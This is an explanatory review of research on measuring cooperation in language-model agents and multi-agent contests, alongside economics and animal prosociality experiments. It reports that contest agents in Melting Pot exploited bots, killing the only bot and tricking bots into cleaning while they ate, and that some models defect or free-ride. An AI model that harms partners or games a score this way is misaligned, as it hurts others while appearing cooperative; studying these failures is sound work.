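After the game, the remaining agents stated how much they would take for each of ten levels of withdrawal by the others. None of these 493 agents planned to take the maximum of 36 units regardless of what the others took. Nearly all the agents without reserves planned to take less as the others took more. When the others took little, Llama agents with a reserve planned to take about 18 units, slightly more than they needed to survive, while those with stated payoffs planned to take 30 or more. Having a reserve shifted Nova's plans in the same direction but didn't change Claude's.

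Downes and colleagues also disclose that the environment contained no actual dilemma, because no agent could help or harm another. Agents received everything they requested, even when the store didn't hold enough. The store's level had no effect on anyone's payoff, and the store could not collapse, because it always refilled to 30 units when empty. An agent with a reserve would have done best to take 36 units every period and finish with 178. The agents that went insolvent through restraint therefore did so without benefiting any other agent.

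All 135 groups kept their store to the end, but it would have lasted just as well if every agent had always taken the maximum. This affects nearly every result. A GovSim-style survival rate would have been 100% for both the most restrained group and the greediest. Downes and colleagues concede that the lack of free riders is to be expected when there is nothing to free-ride on. The questionnaire asked how agents would respond to other agents' withdrawals, although those withdrawals made no difference to them.

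Downes and colleagues suggest that the insolvent agents responded to the dilemma in the description and ignored the payoffs in the program. That may be right, but the agents had been told that the store was shared and limited, and a considerate person who believed this might also have taken little. The Claude agents only narrowly missed the threshold, so some may have miscalculated.

Behavior in the last period is equally ambiguous. The amount taken by Claude agents with stated payoffs jumped to 17.7 units above its mid-game level. Downes and colleagues interpret this as the agents reaching the end of a cooperative script. But a calculating agent would also take more in the last period, and a considerate one might too, since nobody needs the store after the game ends.

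The persistent condition also introduced a calculation, a running balance and the threat of removal all at once. Downes and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the store can run out and one group of agents sees the same balance but faces no penalty for reaching zero. They would also vary the agents' personalities, in case the uniform behavior comes from giving every agent the same prompt.

### The right average from the wrong individuals

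Downes and colleagues consider the mix of strategies in a group more informative than its average cooperation rate. A group in which everyone cooperates 40% of the time has the same average as one in which 40% of members always cooperate and the rest never do. But persuading one defector to change would have a very different effect in each group. In the human experiment that Downes and colleagues cite, which used a different game, about 30% of players were free riders.

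Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, checked both levels. They repeated a large human experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in a network. Of nine open-weight models, Llama 4 came closest to the human cooperation curve, which fell early and then leveled off. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used Llama 4 for the remaining tests, so its good match to the group curve is partly a result of selection. Individual behavior matched less well:

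| Players | Average cooperation | Standard deviation between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| People, regular grid | 37% | 17 points |
| Llama 4, regular grid | 29% | 7 points |
| People, irregular network | 41% | 16 points |
| Llama 4, irregular network | 31% | 15 points |

The models' decision rules also differed from people's. People adjusted their choices to how many of their neighbors had just cooperated. On the grid, Llama 4 agents that had just defected adjusted in the opposite direction. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players made some results look more human, but the decision rules still didn't match.

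Bin Tareaf found a similar gap over time. In the public-goods game, eight of eleven models started near the human average contribution of about half. People's contributions then gradually fall to about 15%, but seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start, and none finished near the human level. Letting players pay to punish one another raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models with usable data. In the dictator game, no model's average gift was close to the human average of 28%.

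Assistant training may also affect cooperation. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested versions of Llama with weakened alignment training, which cooperated at different rates from the originals. However, Downes and colleagues cite a study in which Llama-3-8B was more inclined to cooperate against its own payoff before assistant training than after it. That study covers only one pair of models and one game, but it suggests that some of the cooperation comes from the text the model learned from before assistant training.

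### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment called SanctSim, these models free-rode more in public-goods games and more often declined to pay to punish others. Both the group and the individual models earned less as a result. Bin Tareaf found that instructing Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 points.

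Other results suggest that reasoning is not the cause. Two of the recent models that defected in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games were non-reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

De Melo and colleagues found no general decline in cooperation among reasoning models, which cooperated on 52% to 57% of moves in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, compared with about 43% to 57% for older models. The reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner but only 18% with an exploitative one. They are also newer and differ from the older models in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

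Downes and colleagues predict that reasoning makes a model more likely to choose whatever the stated payoffs reward, so it should increase defection in a one-shot dilemma and cooperation where cooperating earns more. This would reconcile most of the findings, including the newer models' perfect record in the game where cooperating was always best. The SanctSim results fit less well because the free riders earned less, though each may still have been following its immediate incentive.

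The models' choices in the final round of de Melo's game are harder to explain by payoffs alone. Against a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected, as a player maximizing its own points would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, even though defecting against a cooperator would have earned it 2 more points. Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression.

### What is a cooperation rate a rate of?

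A cooperation rate describes a model together with a prompt. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for a public-goods game and then turn them into code. Some prompts asked for a selfish strategy and others for a collective one, using four synonyms for each. Averaged over every possible history of the other players' moves, the strategies cooperated at these rates:

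| Model | Collective prompt | Selfish prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Still, the models interpreted the same request differently, and a developer could use that information. Group size also mattered. When simulated users copied whichever strategies earned more, groups of four achieved 65% of the possible gain in this game, and groups of 64 achieved 4%.

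A single cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of a model's character, and it can't be generalized to another prompt or a larger group. A change in the rate is more informative if the experimenter altered only one thing. A model is responding to payoffs if it cooperates more because a contract makes cooperation profitable, but to the layout if it cooperates less because two actions swapped places in a list.

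Regard for others is harder to establish. The cooperative move has to leave the model worse off and actually benefit someone else, with no prospect of anything in return and no instruction about what to maximize. Claude's final-round cooperation meets at least the first two conditions, but it could also be a habit from the previous 19 rounds or an imitation of how decent players behave in stories. An experimenter could increase what Claude gives up by cooperating in the final round, rename the actions, and see when it stops cooperating.

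## Does a high cooperation score reflect prosocial ability?

In 2023, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored a contest for agents that can cooperate with strangers. To measure cooperative intelligence, the organizers tested the teams' agents in Melting Pot alongside bots the agents had never met. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, with many partners and in many environments.

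The contest score was the average return of a team's own agents, as is usual in Melting Pot. It measured how well those agents achieved their goals, but not social welfare. The organizers tried to compensate by choosing scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. But in many of these scenarios, an agent could also achieve its goals without promoting anyone else's welfare.

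Twenty-three teams reached the final, which consisted of 51 held-out scenarios in four worlds. Teams couldn't see the code for these scenarios. A score of 1 matched the best of Melting Pot's baseline agents, and eight teams scored higher. The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each world instead of training its agents.

### The winning rules

In the prisoner's dilemma world, eight players collect red or green tokens before they interact, and red stands for defection. The winning agents went for red tokens whenever they could see any, and took green ones only when they saw no red.

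In Clean Up, the agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners, and the others at the wall only ate apples. A cleaner left to eat after seeing no dirt for a while, or after seeing two or three other players in the water. In Territory, where nine players claim walls and can kill one another, the agents opened with a fixed sequence of moves. Any neighbor that didn't make the same moves had to be a bot, and the agents later attacked bots they could reach.

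Other teams had similar ideas. Team Rookie wanted its agents to recognize one another by turning blue, but the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue and didn't notice until the last day. MeltingTeam thought the ideal policy in the prisoner's dilemma world was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the bots. Its agents couldn't easily tell each other from the bots, so the team trained them to cooperate with everyone, which an observer might have taken for goodwill toward strangers.

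Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the bots with low returns, especially if the team had written its rules by hand. In one episode, two agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory. In a Clean Up scenario where the bots start cleaning once another player does, the agents got the bots to clean and then ate apples.

The held-out scenarios protected against this less than the organizers had hoped. Teams could study the code of 22 public scenarios, and for ten days they could adjust their agents using scores from 12 of the 51 held-out ones. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the final scenarios also resembled the public ones too closely. The top two teams did very well in a few worlds and badly in others. For future contests, the organizers suggest ranking teams on each world separately and using several measures of welfare.

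### From 16 demands to seven abilities

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which abilities the contest scores reflected. All five authors had also worked on the contest report.

Tešić and colleagues started from the organizers' labels, which mark whether each scenario involves each of 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Partner choice and ostracism appeared in exactly the same scenarios as time pressure, and sanctioning in the same ones as teaching, so they removed partner choice, ostracism, and sanctioning as duplicates. They then kept only the demands associated with lower scores, because a demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, being a visitor among a majority of bots, and a demand labeled "prosocial newcomers".

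Most entries had played each scenario 80 times. Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, which gave 816 scores per entry. To these they fitted a statistical model with eight main quantities for each entry. Seven are abilities, written $\theta_j$, one for each demand $j$. The eighth is a base chance, $\rho$, which stands in for the ability wherever a demand is absent. If $\delta_{i,j}$ is 1 when scenario $i$ has demand $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

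$$\lambda_{i,j} = (1-\delta_{i,j})\,\rho + \delta_{i,j}\,\theta_j, \qquad \Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{i,j}$$

The local success $\lambda_{i,j}$ equals the base chance if the demand is absent and the ability if the demand is present. The predicted score $\Lambda_i$ is the product of all seven local successes. If a scenario requires an ability that is near zero, the predicted score is also near zero, however strong the other abilities are.

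### Two invented agents

Suppose agent A has a base chance of 0.98 and a reciprocity of 0.5. Agent B has a base chance of 0.90 and a reciprocity of 0.8.

| Scenario | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No demands | 0.98⁷ = 0.87 | 0.90⁷ = 0.48 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.98⁶ × 0.5 = 0.44 | 0.90⁶ × 0.8 = 0.43 |

The model predicts that A will narrowly win even when the scenario requires reciprocity, at which B is much better. B's reciprocity is 1.6 times A's, while A's base chance is only 1.09 times B's. But the formula multiplies by the base chance six times, which raises A's advantage to a factor of about 1.67 (1.09⁶). If the formula used the base chance only once, A would score 0.49 and B 0.72. A's predicted win therefore reflects the formula as much as A's behavior.

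The formula also makes the base chance easy to misread. In a scenario without demands, the model raises it to the seventh power, so a base chance of 0.85 predicts a score of about 0.32. Tešić and colleagues, however, describe the base chance as an entry's probability of success when no demands are present.

### Three real entries

The published estimates allow the same calculation for actual contest entries. Team 1 is the contest winner.

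| | Team 2, submission 6 | Team 1, submission 3 | Team 4, submission 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.853 | 0.837 | 0.806 |
| Reciprocity | 0.538 | 0.416 | 0.834 |
| Visitor ability | 0.724 | 0.974 | 0.518 |
| Predicted score, no demands | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Predicted score, reciprocity only | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Predicted score, visitor only | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Here the order changes, with Team 4's entry ranking last when the scenario has no demands and first when it requires only reciprocity. So an entry with a high base chance doesn't always rank first, and the model can represent an entry that does well overall but poorly where reciprocity matters.

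Team 4's reciprocity is higher than its base chance, so its predicted score rises slightly when the scenario requires reciprocity. The same is true of the winner as a visitor. For these entries, the demand makes the scenario easier, although a demand is supposed to make it harder.

### How much of this is a finding?

Tešić and colleagues report that higher-scoring entries had significantly higher base chances. Some lower-scoring entries had more reciprocity and convention following than some of the top ones, while the entries differed little on teaching, forgiveness and time pressure. They conclude that prosocial ability alone doesn't necessarily produce high scores, and that leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in situations where cooperation wasn't advantageous.

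The link between base chance and score is partly built in. Even a scenario with two demands has five factors of $\rho$, so the base chance affects nearly every prediction. An entry that does well across the contest will therefore almost inevitably get a high base chance.

The formula also tends to give successful entries lower abilities. Suppose two entries both score 0.25 in scenarios that require only reciprocity, but one has a base chance of 0.853 and the other 0.806. Reproducing that score requires a reciprocity of 0.25/0.853⁶ = 0.65 for the first and 0.25/0.806⁶ = 0.91 for the second. The second therefore looks far more prosocial, even though both scored the same in these scenarios.

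If the first entry is generally more competent but does no better when it has to reciprocate, it may be worse at reciprocating. This inference assumes that competence carries over between scenarios exactly as the formula describes. A simpler check, before fitting any model, would be to compare each entry's average score in scenarios that have a given demand with its average in scenarios that don't.

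The winner's estimated reciprocity, 0.416, is among the lowest. Its source code independently shows that its agents preferred red tokens in the prisoner's dilemma world, so the low estimate is probably right. Tešić and colleagues suggest that several trained entries with high base chances may have specialized in a similar way, but the evidence for those is only statistical.

The ability estimates are also less certain than the base chances. For Team 2's entry in the table, the likely range is 0.846 to 0.859 for the base chance and 0.25 to 0.51 for prosocial newcomers. Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, which leaves little data for estimating the corresponding abilities.

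Even with the duplicates removed, the labels are ambiguous. The ability called "time pressure" could equally well be called "ostracism" or "partner choice", because the data can't distinguish them. Tešić and colleagues also excluded another six demands that weren't associated with lower scores. They acknowledge that these demands might represent important abilities too, but they had too little data to include them. The model also doesn't account for which world a scenario belongs to, so an entry that is bad at one world may appear to lack the abilities that world requires.

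For several entries, the demands predicted scores poorly, so Tešić and colleagues discuss the abilities only of entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in the test scores. Predicting these scores was probably easier than predicting scores in a new scenario. Each scenario contributed 16 scores for most entries, but the test set had 163, which isn't a multiple of 16, so at least one scenario must have supplied scores for both fitting and testing. If the split was random, nearly all of them did.

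### What 445 benchmark papers leave out

The contest is unusual mainly in how thoroughly its organizers examined their own score. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

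The contest did better than many of these benchmarks because it had a definition and reported confidence intervals for the team rankings. Its main fault was that the metric left out half of the definition, which narrow confidence intervals don't fix. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers explain how the task follows from the definition and how the metric follows from the task. They also recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately, which Tešić and colleagues attempted after the contest.

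The review covers papers at leading conferences, so it misses benchmarks that companies released on their own. Reviewers also had to make judgment calls, and when two of them independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test may also be valid even if the paper that presents it offers no evidence of validity.

### Safety scores and general capability

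The base chance is supposed to represent general competence, the part of a score unrelated to cooperation. Scores on safety benchmarks for language models may also partly reflect general competence. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely these scores correlate with general capability.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated the ranking of models by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of −100% means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

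| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

On all three benchmarks, a higher score means safer behavior. ETHICS scores correlated more strongly with general capability than the capability benchmarks did with one another (67.5% on average), so a better ETHICS score was weak evidence of better morals. On the other two benchmarks, more capable models tended to score worse.

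Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests of moral knowledge measure capability, while tests of what a model tends to do may measure something else. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability. The distinction rests on three benchmarks here, and MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models, so its ranking of them depends on small gaps. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for current ones.

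A cooperation score reflects both what a model knows and how it tends to act. In GovSim's fishing game, models that were better at working out a sustainable catch kept their fish alive for longer, but in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, the newer models almost always defected. Greater capability can therefore raise or lower a cooperation score, depending on whether the game rewards restraint or defection.

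### Do tests with the same name agree?

If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouping the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure.

The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four barely separated the best models from the middling ones. On the other four, scores depended too much on the format of the answer. In one of these, bAbI, models were instructed to reply with a single word, although 52 of the questions needed a two-step route such as "west north". 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

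Desai and colleagues calculated how closely each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks agreed in ranking models. They then compared pairs that shared a concept with pairs that didn't. This adapts the checks for convergent and discriminant validity, in which a psychologist normally compares a new test with an established one. But few AI benchmarks have been validated, so we can't tell from a low correlation which benchmark is flawed, if either is.

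Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same concept consistently correlated with each other, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks with the same label, which fits what Ren and colleagues found two years earlier.

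In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues used answers to individual questions from 37 of the benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave each language model a single ability for both, and another that gave it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two statistical models predicted answers that had been set aside, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among pairs that shared a concept, separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The difference is consistent with the first analysis, though both improvements are small.

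Scoring format also mattered. Some benchmarks use another language model to judge the answers, while others check for an exact match or offer multiple choice. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

Desai and colleagues also looked at individual benchmarks, including BBQ, a widely used test of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

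Tests can agree only weakly and still be sound if they measure different parts of a composite. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, adds up five signs that needn't correlate with one another. A safety concept may be a composite of the same kind, but if so, researchers shouldn't name a score on one component after the whole concept.

### Testing the cooperation tests

All the benchmarks in the study by Desai and colleagues were single-turn, meaning the model receives one prompt and gives one answer. The researchers left out longer tasks to limit computing costs, and their safety concepts did not include cooperation. The study is therefore a reason to check whether multi-agent tests agree with one another, but it is not evidence that they disagree.

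The contest provides a little evidence. Its leading teams did well in some worlds and badly in others, so a team's rank in one world was a poor predictor of its rank in another. That may be reasonable, since cleaning a river and defending a room require different skills. However, each entry contained a separate set of agents for every world, so a correlation between worlds would describe a team's methods rather than any single agent. Language models are better suited to this check because the same model can play every game without retraining.

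A useful study would test the same models in several cooperation games and score each game in more than one way, such as by the model's own return and by its partners' returns. If the models' scores correlated across games only when measured by their own returns, the correlation might reflect skill at earning points. A correlation in partners' returns would be better evidence of a tendency to benefit others, unless partners earned more only because the models left points uncollected.

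Researchers can also compare scenarios that differ only in the bots. The contest's public scenarios included bots that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and bots that defect forever once somebody defects on them. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and two agents each meet the same bot ten times. One agent always defects and the other always cooperates.

| Type of bot | Defector earns | Its bot earns | Cooperator earns | Its bot earns |
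|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Retaliates forever | 14 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 32 | 4.5 | 30 | 30 |

The defector has the higher average, so it would win a contest that scored only the agents' own returns. The separate rows show that it earns 36 fewer points with a bot that retaliates than with one that doesn't, and the bots' returns show at whose expense it succeeds. The cooperator's steady 30 points don't show whether it gives any weight to what the bots earn. If more than about 56% of the bots retaliate, an agent that can't tell the two kinds apart earns more by always cooperating than by always defecting, whether or not it gives their returns any weight.

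## What have economists and animal psychologists learned about their own sharing tests?

AI researchers have only begun to check whether their cooperation tests agree with one another. For about twenty years, economists have been testing whether people who share in a game also share outside it, which is harder to check. Their results matter for toy environments because AI researchers took many of the games from economics, along with the usual interpretation of them. When a language model gives away 30 of its 100 points, researchers call the gift generous because economists have long described people's gifts that way.

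An ape can't explain its choices, so animal psychologists needed experiments to find out whether an animal that fed its partner had paid any attention to the partner.

### Levitt and List's challenge

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argued that laboratories often make people look kinder than they are elsewhere. They treat a person's utility as the sum of a moral payoff $M$ and a wealth payoff $W$:

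$$U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $v$ the stakes, $n$ the strength of the social norm against the action, and $s$ the amount of scrutiny. If the most profitable action is selfish, more scrutiny makes it less attractive, while higher stakes usually make it more attractive. A typical laboratory experiment has small stakes and an experimenter who records every choice.

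Some of their best evidence comes from an experiment with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although the rules didn't require it. At a card show, where the dealers didn't know about the experiment, this pattern nearly vanished unless the buyer could verify a card's quality and might come back. In another study that Levitt and List cite, people in a laboratory gave 60% of their money to charities they had never given to before.

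Other results are less clear. In one dictator experiment, 46% of people gave away at least $3 of their $10, but only 16% did so when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Later experiments cast doubt on that difference. Raising the stakes from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the money, but raising them from $10 to $40 made no perceptible difference. Levitt and List also acknowledge that laboratory experiments can understate kindness, since most pair strangers rather than family or friends.

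Defenders of laboratory games replied that critics expected too much of the games. The economist Colin Camerer argued that an experiment about general principles doesn't need to forecast behavior in any particular place. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, disagree with Camerer but defend the laboratory on other grounds. They argue that most experiments are meant to find the direction of an effect, not its size. The direction carries over to the field if increasing the factor that the experimenter changes always moves the behavior the same way, and no other difference between laboratory and field reverses the relationship. Levitt and List had already accepted that directions often carry over, so the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to.

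Both sides also want more evidence from outside the laboratory. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List conclude that economists can't say much about how well experimental results generalize until more field experiments connect the laboratory to the settings of interest. List still supports laboratory work, and titled a 2026 paper *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*.

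Kessler and Vesterlund's defense works for some claims about artificial agents. The finding that contracts increase cooperation among language models could hold in other settings even if the size of the increase differs. But a model's score is normally used to compare it with other models, and that comparison carries over to another setting only if the models rank in roughly the same order there. Contracts could still increase cooperation in a setting where the ranking changed.

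### What if the giver can also take?

In a standard dictator game, the least generous choice is to give nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5. In the baseline version, the dictator could pass on any part of the extra $5. Other versions also let the dictator take up to $1 or up to $5 of the partner's money. In the last version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

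| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

When dictators were also allowed to take $1, the share who gave money fell by half, from about 71%. This shouldn't happen if dictators give because they prefer that division of the money to every other one on offer. A dictator who gives $2 for that reason has already turned down the chance to give nothing, so the even more selfish option of taking $1 shouldn't change her mind. Dictators who gave nothing might start to take, but the share who give should stay the same.

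List suggests that people infer what others expect of them from the options they are given. If an experimenter hands someone money and asks how much to share, giving nothing looks mean. If that person can also take money from the other player, giving nothing looks fairly decent. Many people didn't take all they could, though, so the results don't show that people are simply selfish. When the money was earned, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took.

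The food room is closer to the give-only version. An agent there can keep its partner from the food but can't take anything the partner already has. Designers could add a way to take points from the partner and see whether agents that used to yield still do.

### Do the games predict anything else?

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested the same people inside and outside the laboratory. They recruited 363 participants in London for three sessions in one week. In the first session, participants reported how often they had done things like giving money to charity. In the second, they played seven one-shot games for real money, including dictator, trust and public-goods games.

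The third session was a decoy about consumer products. As participants left with £30 in notes and coins, each faced one of five situations that looked unrelated to the study. An assistant asked for help with two large boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Of those asked, 88% helped with the boxes, 70% lent their phone and 33% gave to the environmental charity.

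Decisions in the different games were often related. But only one of the 48 correlations between the games and the field situations was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the published study, reports one significant correlation out of 40, and none after correcting for the number of tests.

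Each situation had only 44 to 73 usable participants. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed weak relationships, though it is much better evidence against strong ones.

The published version, by Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), also pooled earlier studies. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation between games and field behavior in those studies was 0.14, and that 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant. A correlation of 0.14 means that behavior in the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in field behavior.

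Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to raise the correlation by making the dictator game more like a charity collection. Different groups played most of the versions. Afterward, all participants met a charity collector on campus, and a few weeks later they received an email about volunteering.

| Dictator game | Correlation with donations | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
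| Standard, another student receives the money | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A charity receives the money | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Same, and players earn the money first | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Same, and an assistant collects it in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The last version predicts donations well, but it is hardly a game anymore, because in both the test and the donation it predicts, a woman with a bucket asks students for some of the money they have just received. The improvement didn't extend to volunteering. Donations and interest in volunteering correlated at only 0.02, so no single score could have predicted both well.

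### Would more rounds help?

A single choice is a noisy measure, since a person may misread the instructions or be in a bad mood. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, had students play eight versions of three games, each version with different payoffs. They compared the choices of 178 students with twelve measures of prosocial behavior, such as willingness to give blood, past donations and environmental habits. These are the average correlations:

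| Game | One trial, one behavior | Eight trials, one behavior | One trial, all behaviors | Eight trials, all behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Public goods | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Commons | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Extra trials helped most in the prisoner's dilemma, where a single trial has only two possible outcomes. Combining the behaviors also helped. But even a correlation of 0.28 leaves about 92% of the variation unexplained. And the students reported their own behavior, so someone who wanted to look good could do so in both parts of the study.

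Students' choices in the eight versions of the commons game were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their combined score barely predicted anything. Environments built on the same idea, such as GovSim and Commons Harvest, could have the same problem. A gridworld score averaged over 100 episodes could be just as stable and still predict very little.

A second study, *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023), followed people's daily prosocial behavior for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. Single acts were again only weakly related to the games, but aggregation raised the correlation substantially. The games may therefore partly reflect a person's general tendency but be nearly useless for predicting a single act, such as whether that person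 will carry a box.

But researchers must specify what a game should predict before they can test its predictions. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals. About two thirds linked their games to behavior outside the laboratory, but they named 46 different settings, from tipping to military action. With so many possible settings, a researcher can dismiss a failed prediction as irrelevant and explain a successful one with an analogy made up afterward. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla also surveyed experimental economists and combined their answers into a list of settings to test. Designers of toy environments could also choose their target settings in advance.

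### The prosocial choice test

Animal psychologists often use a simpler test than the dictator game. An animal chooses between an option that delivers food only to itself and one that delivers the same food to itself plus a portion to a partner in the next enclosure. The chooser gives up no food by helping, so even a slight regard for the partner should make the second option more attractive.

Suppose a chimpanzee picks the generous option 60% of the time. It may care about its partner, or it may just reach for whichever tray holds more food. The standard control is to repeat the test with the partner's enclosure empty. If the chimpanzee still picks the generous option 60% of the time, the partner's presence did not affect its choice.

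Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) ran this comparison with chimpanzees from two captive populations, in *Chimpanzees Are Indifferent to the Welfare of Unrelated Group Members*. The animals were no more likely to choose the generous option when a familiar partner was there to benefit. The control kept a preference for the fuller tray from being mistaken for kindness, but it didn't show whether the chimpanzees were indifferent or hadn't understood that their choice fed someone else. One way to check is to give the chooser access to both enclosures, since an animal that understands the apparatus should then prefer the option with two portions.

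Horner, Carter and colleagues (2011) simplified the task in *Spontaneous Prosocial Choice by Chimpanzees*. Seven female chimpanzees chose between tokens of two colors, one of which could be exchanged for food for both animals. They preferred that token, although they chose it less often when the partner begged directly or put pressure on them. So the earlier result may have depended partly on the apparatus. But the chooser gave up nothing by feeding the partner, so the test can't show altruism, whichever result is right.

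Chimpanzees also seemed helpful in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (2007), where Warneken, Hare and colleagues let them unfasten a door so that another chimpanzee could reach food. *The Nature of Prosociality in Chimpanzees* (Tennie, Jensen and Call, 2016) tested this kind of helping with two groups. In one group, an action released a box of food to the partner, while in the other, the same action kept the partner from getting the food. The chimpanzees performed the action regardless of its effect on the partner. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with an empty enclosure, because the partner is present in both cases and only the consequence changes.

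### Why does a rat open the door?

In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason put one rat in an arena with a cage-mate trapped in a tube. Over several days, most of the free rats learned to open the tube. They didn't open tubes that were empty or held an object, so the door wasn't the attraction. When a second tube held chocolate, the free rats opened both and often left some chocolate for the other rat.

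An obvious alternative explanation is that the rat wants company, since it can play with a freed cage-mate. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats still opened the door when this released the cage-mate into a separate area. Silberberg, Allouch and colleagues (2014) disputed the empathy interpretation in *Desire for Social Contact, Not Empathy, May Explain "Rescue" Behavior in Rats*. A rat that has learned to open a door for company may keep opening it for a while after doing so no longer brings company.

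A third possibility is that the trapped rat's distress is unpleasant for the free rat, which opens the door to relieve its own discomfort. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016) fits this account. Rats on an anti-anxiety drug still opened tubes to get chocolate but mostly didn't open them to free a trapped rat. More door-opening experiments won't settle whether the undrugged rats were selfish, because that depends on the definition of empathy, and many people count being upset by another's distress as part of it.

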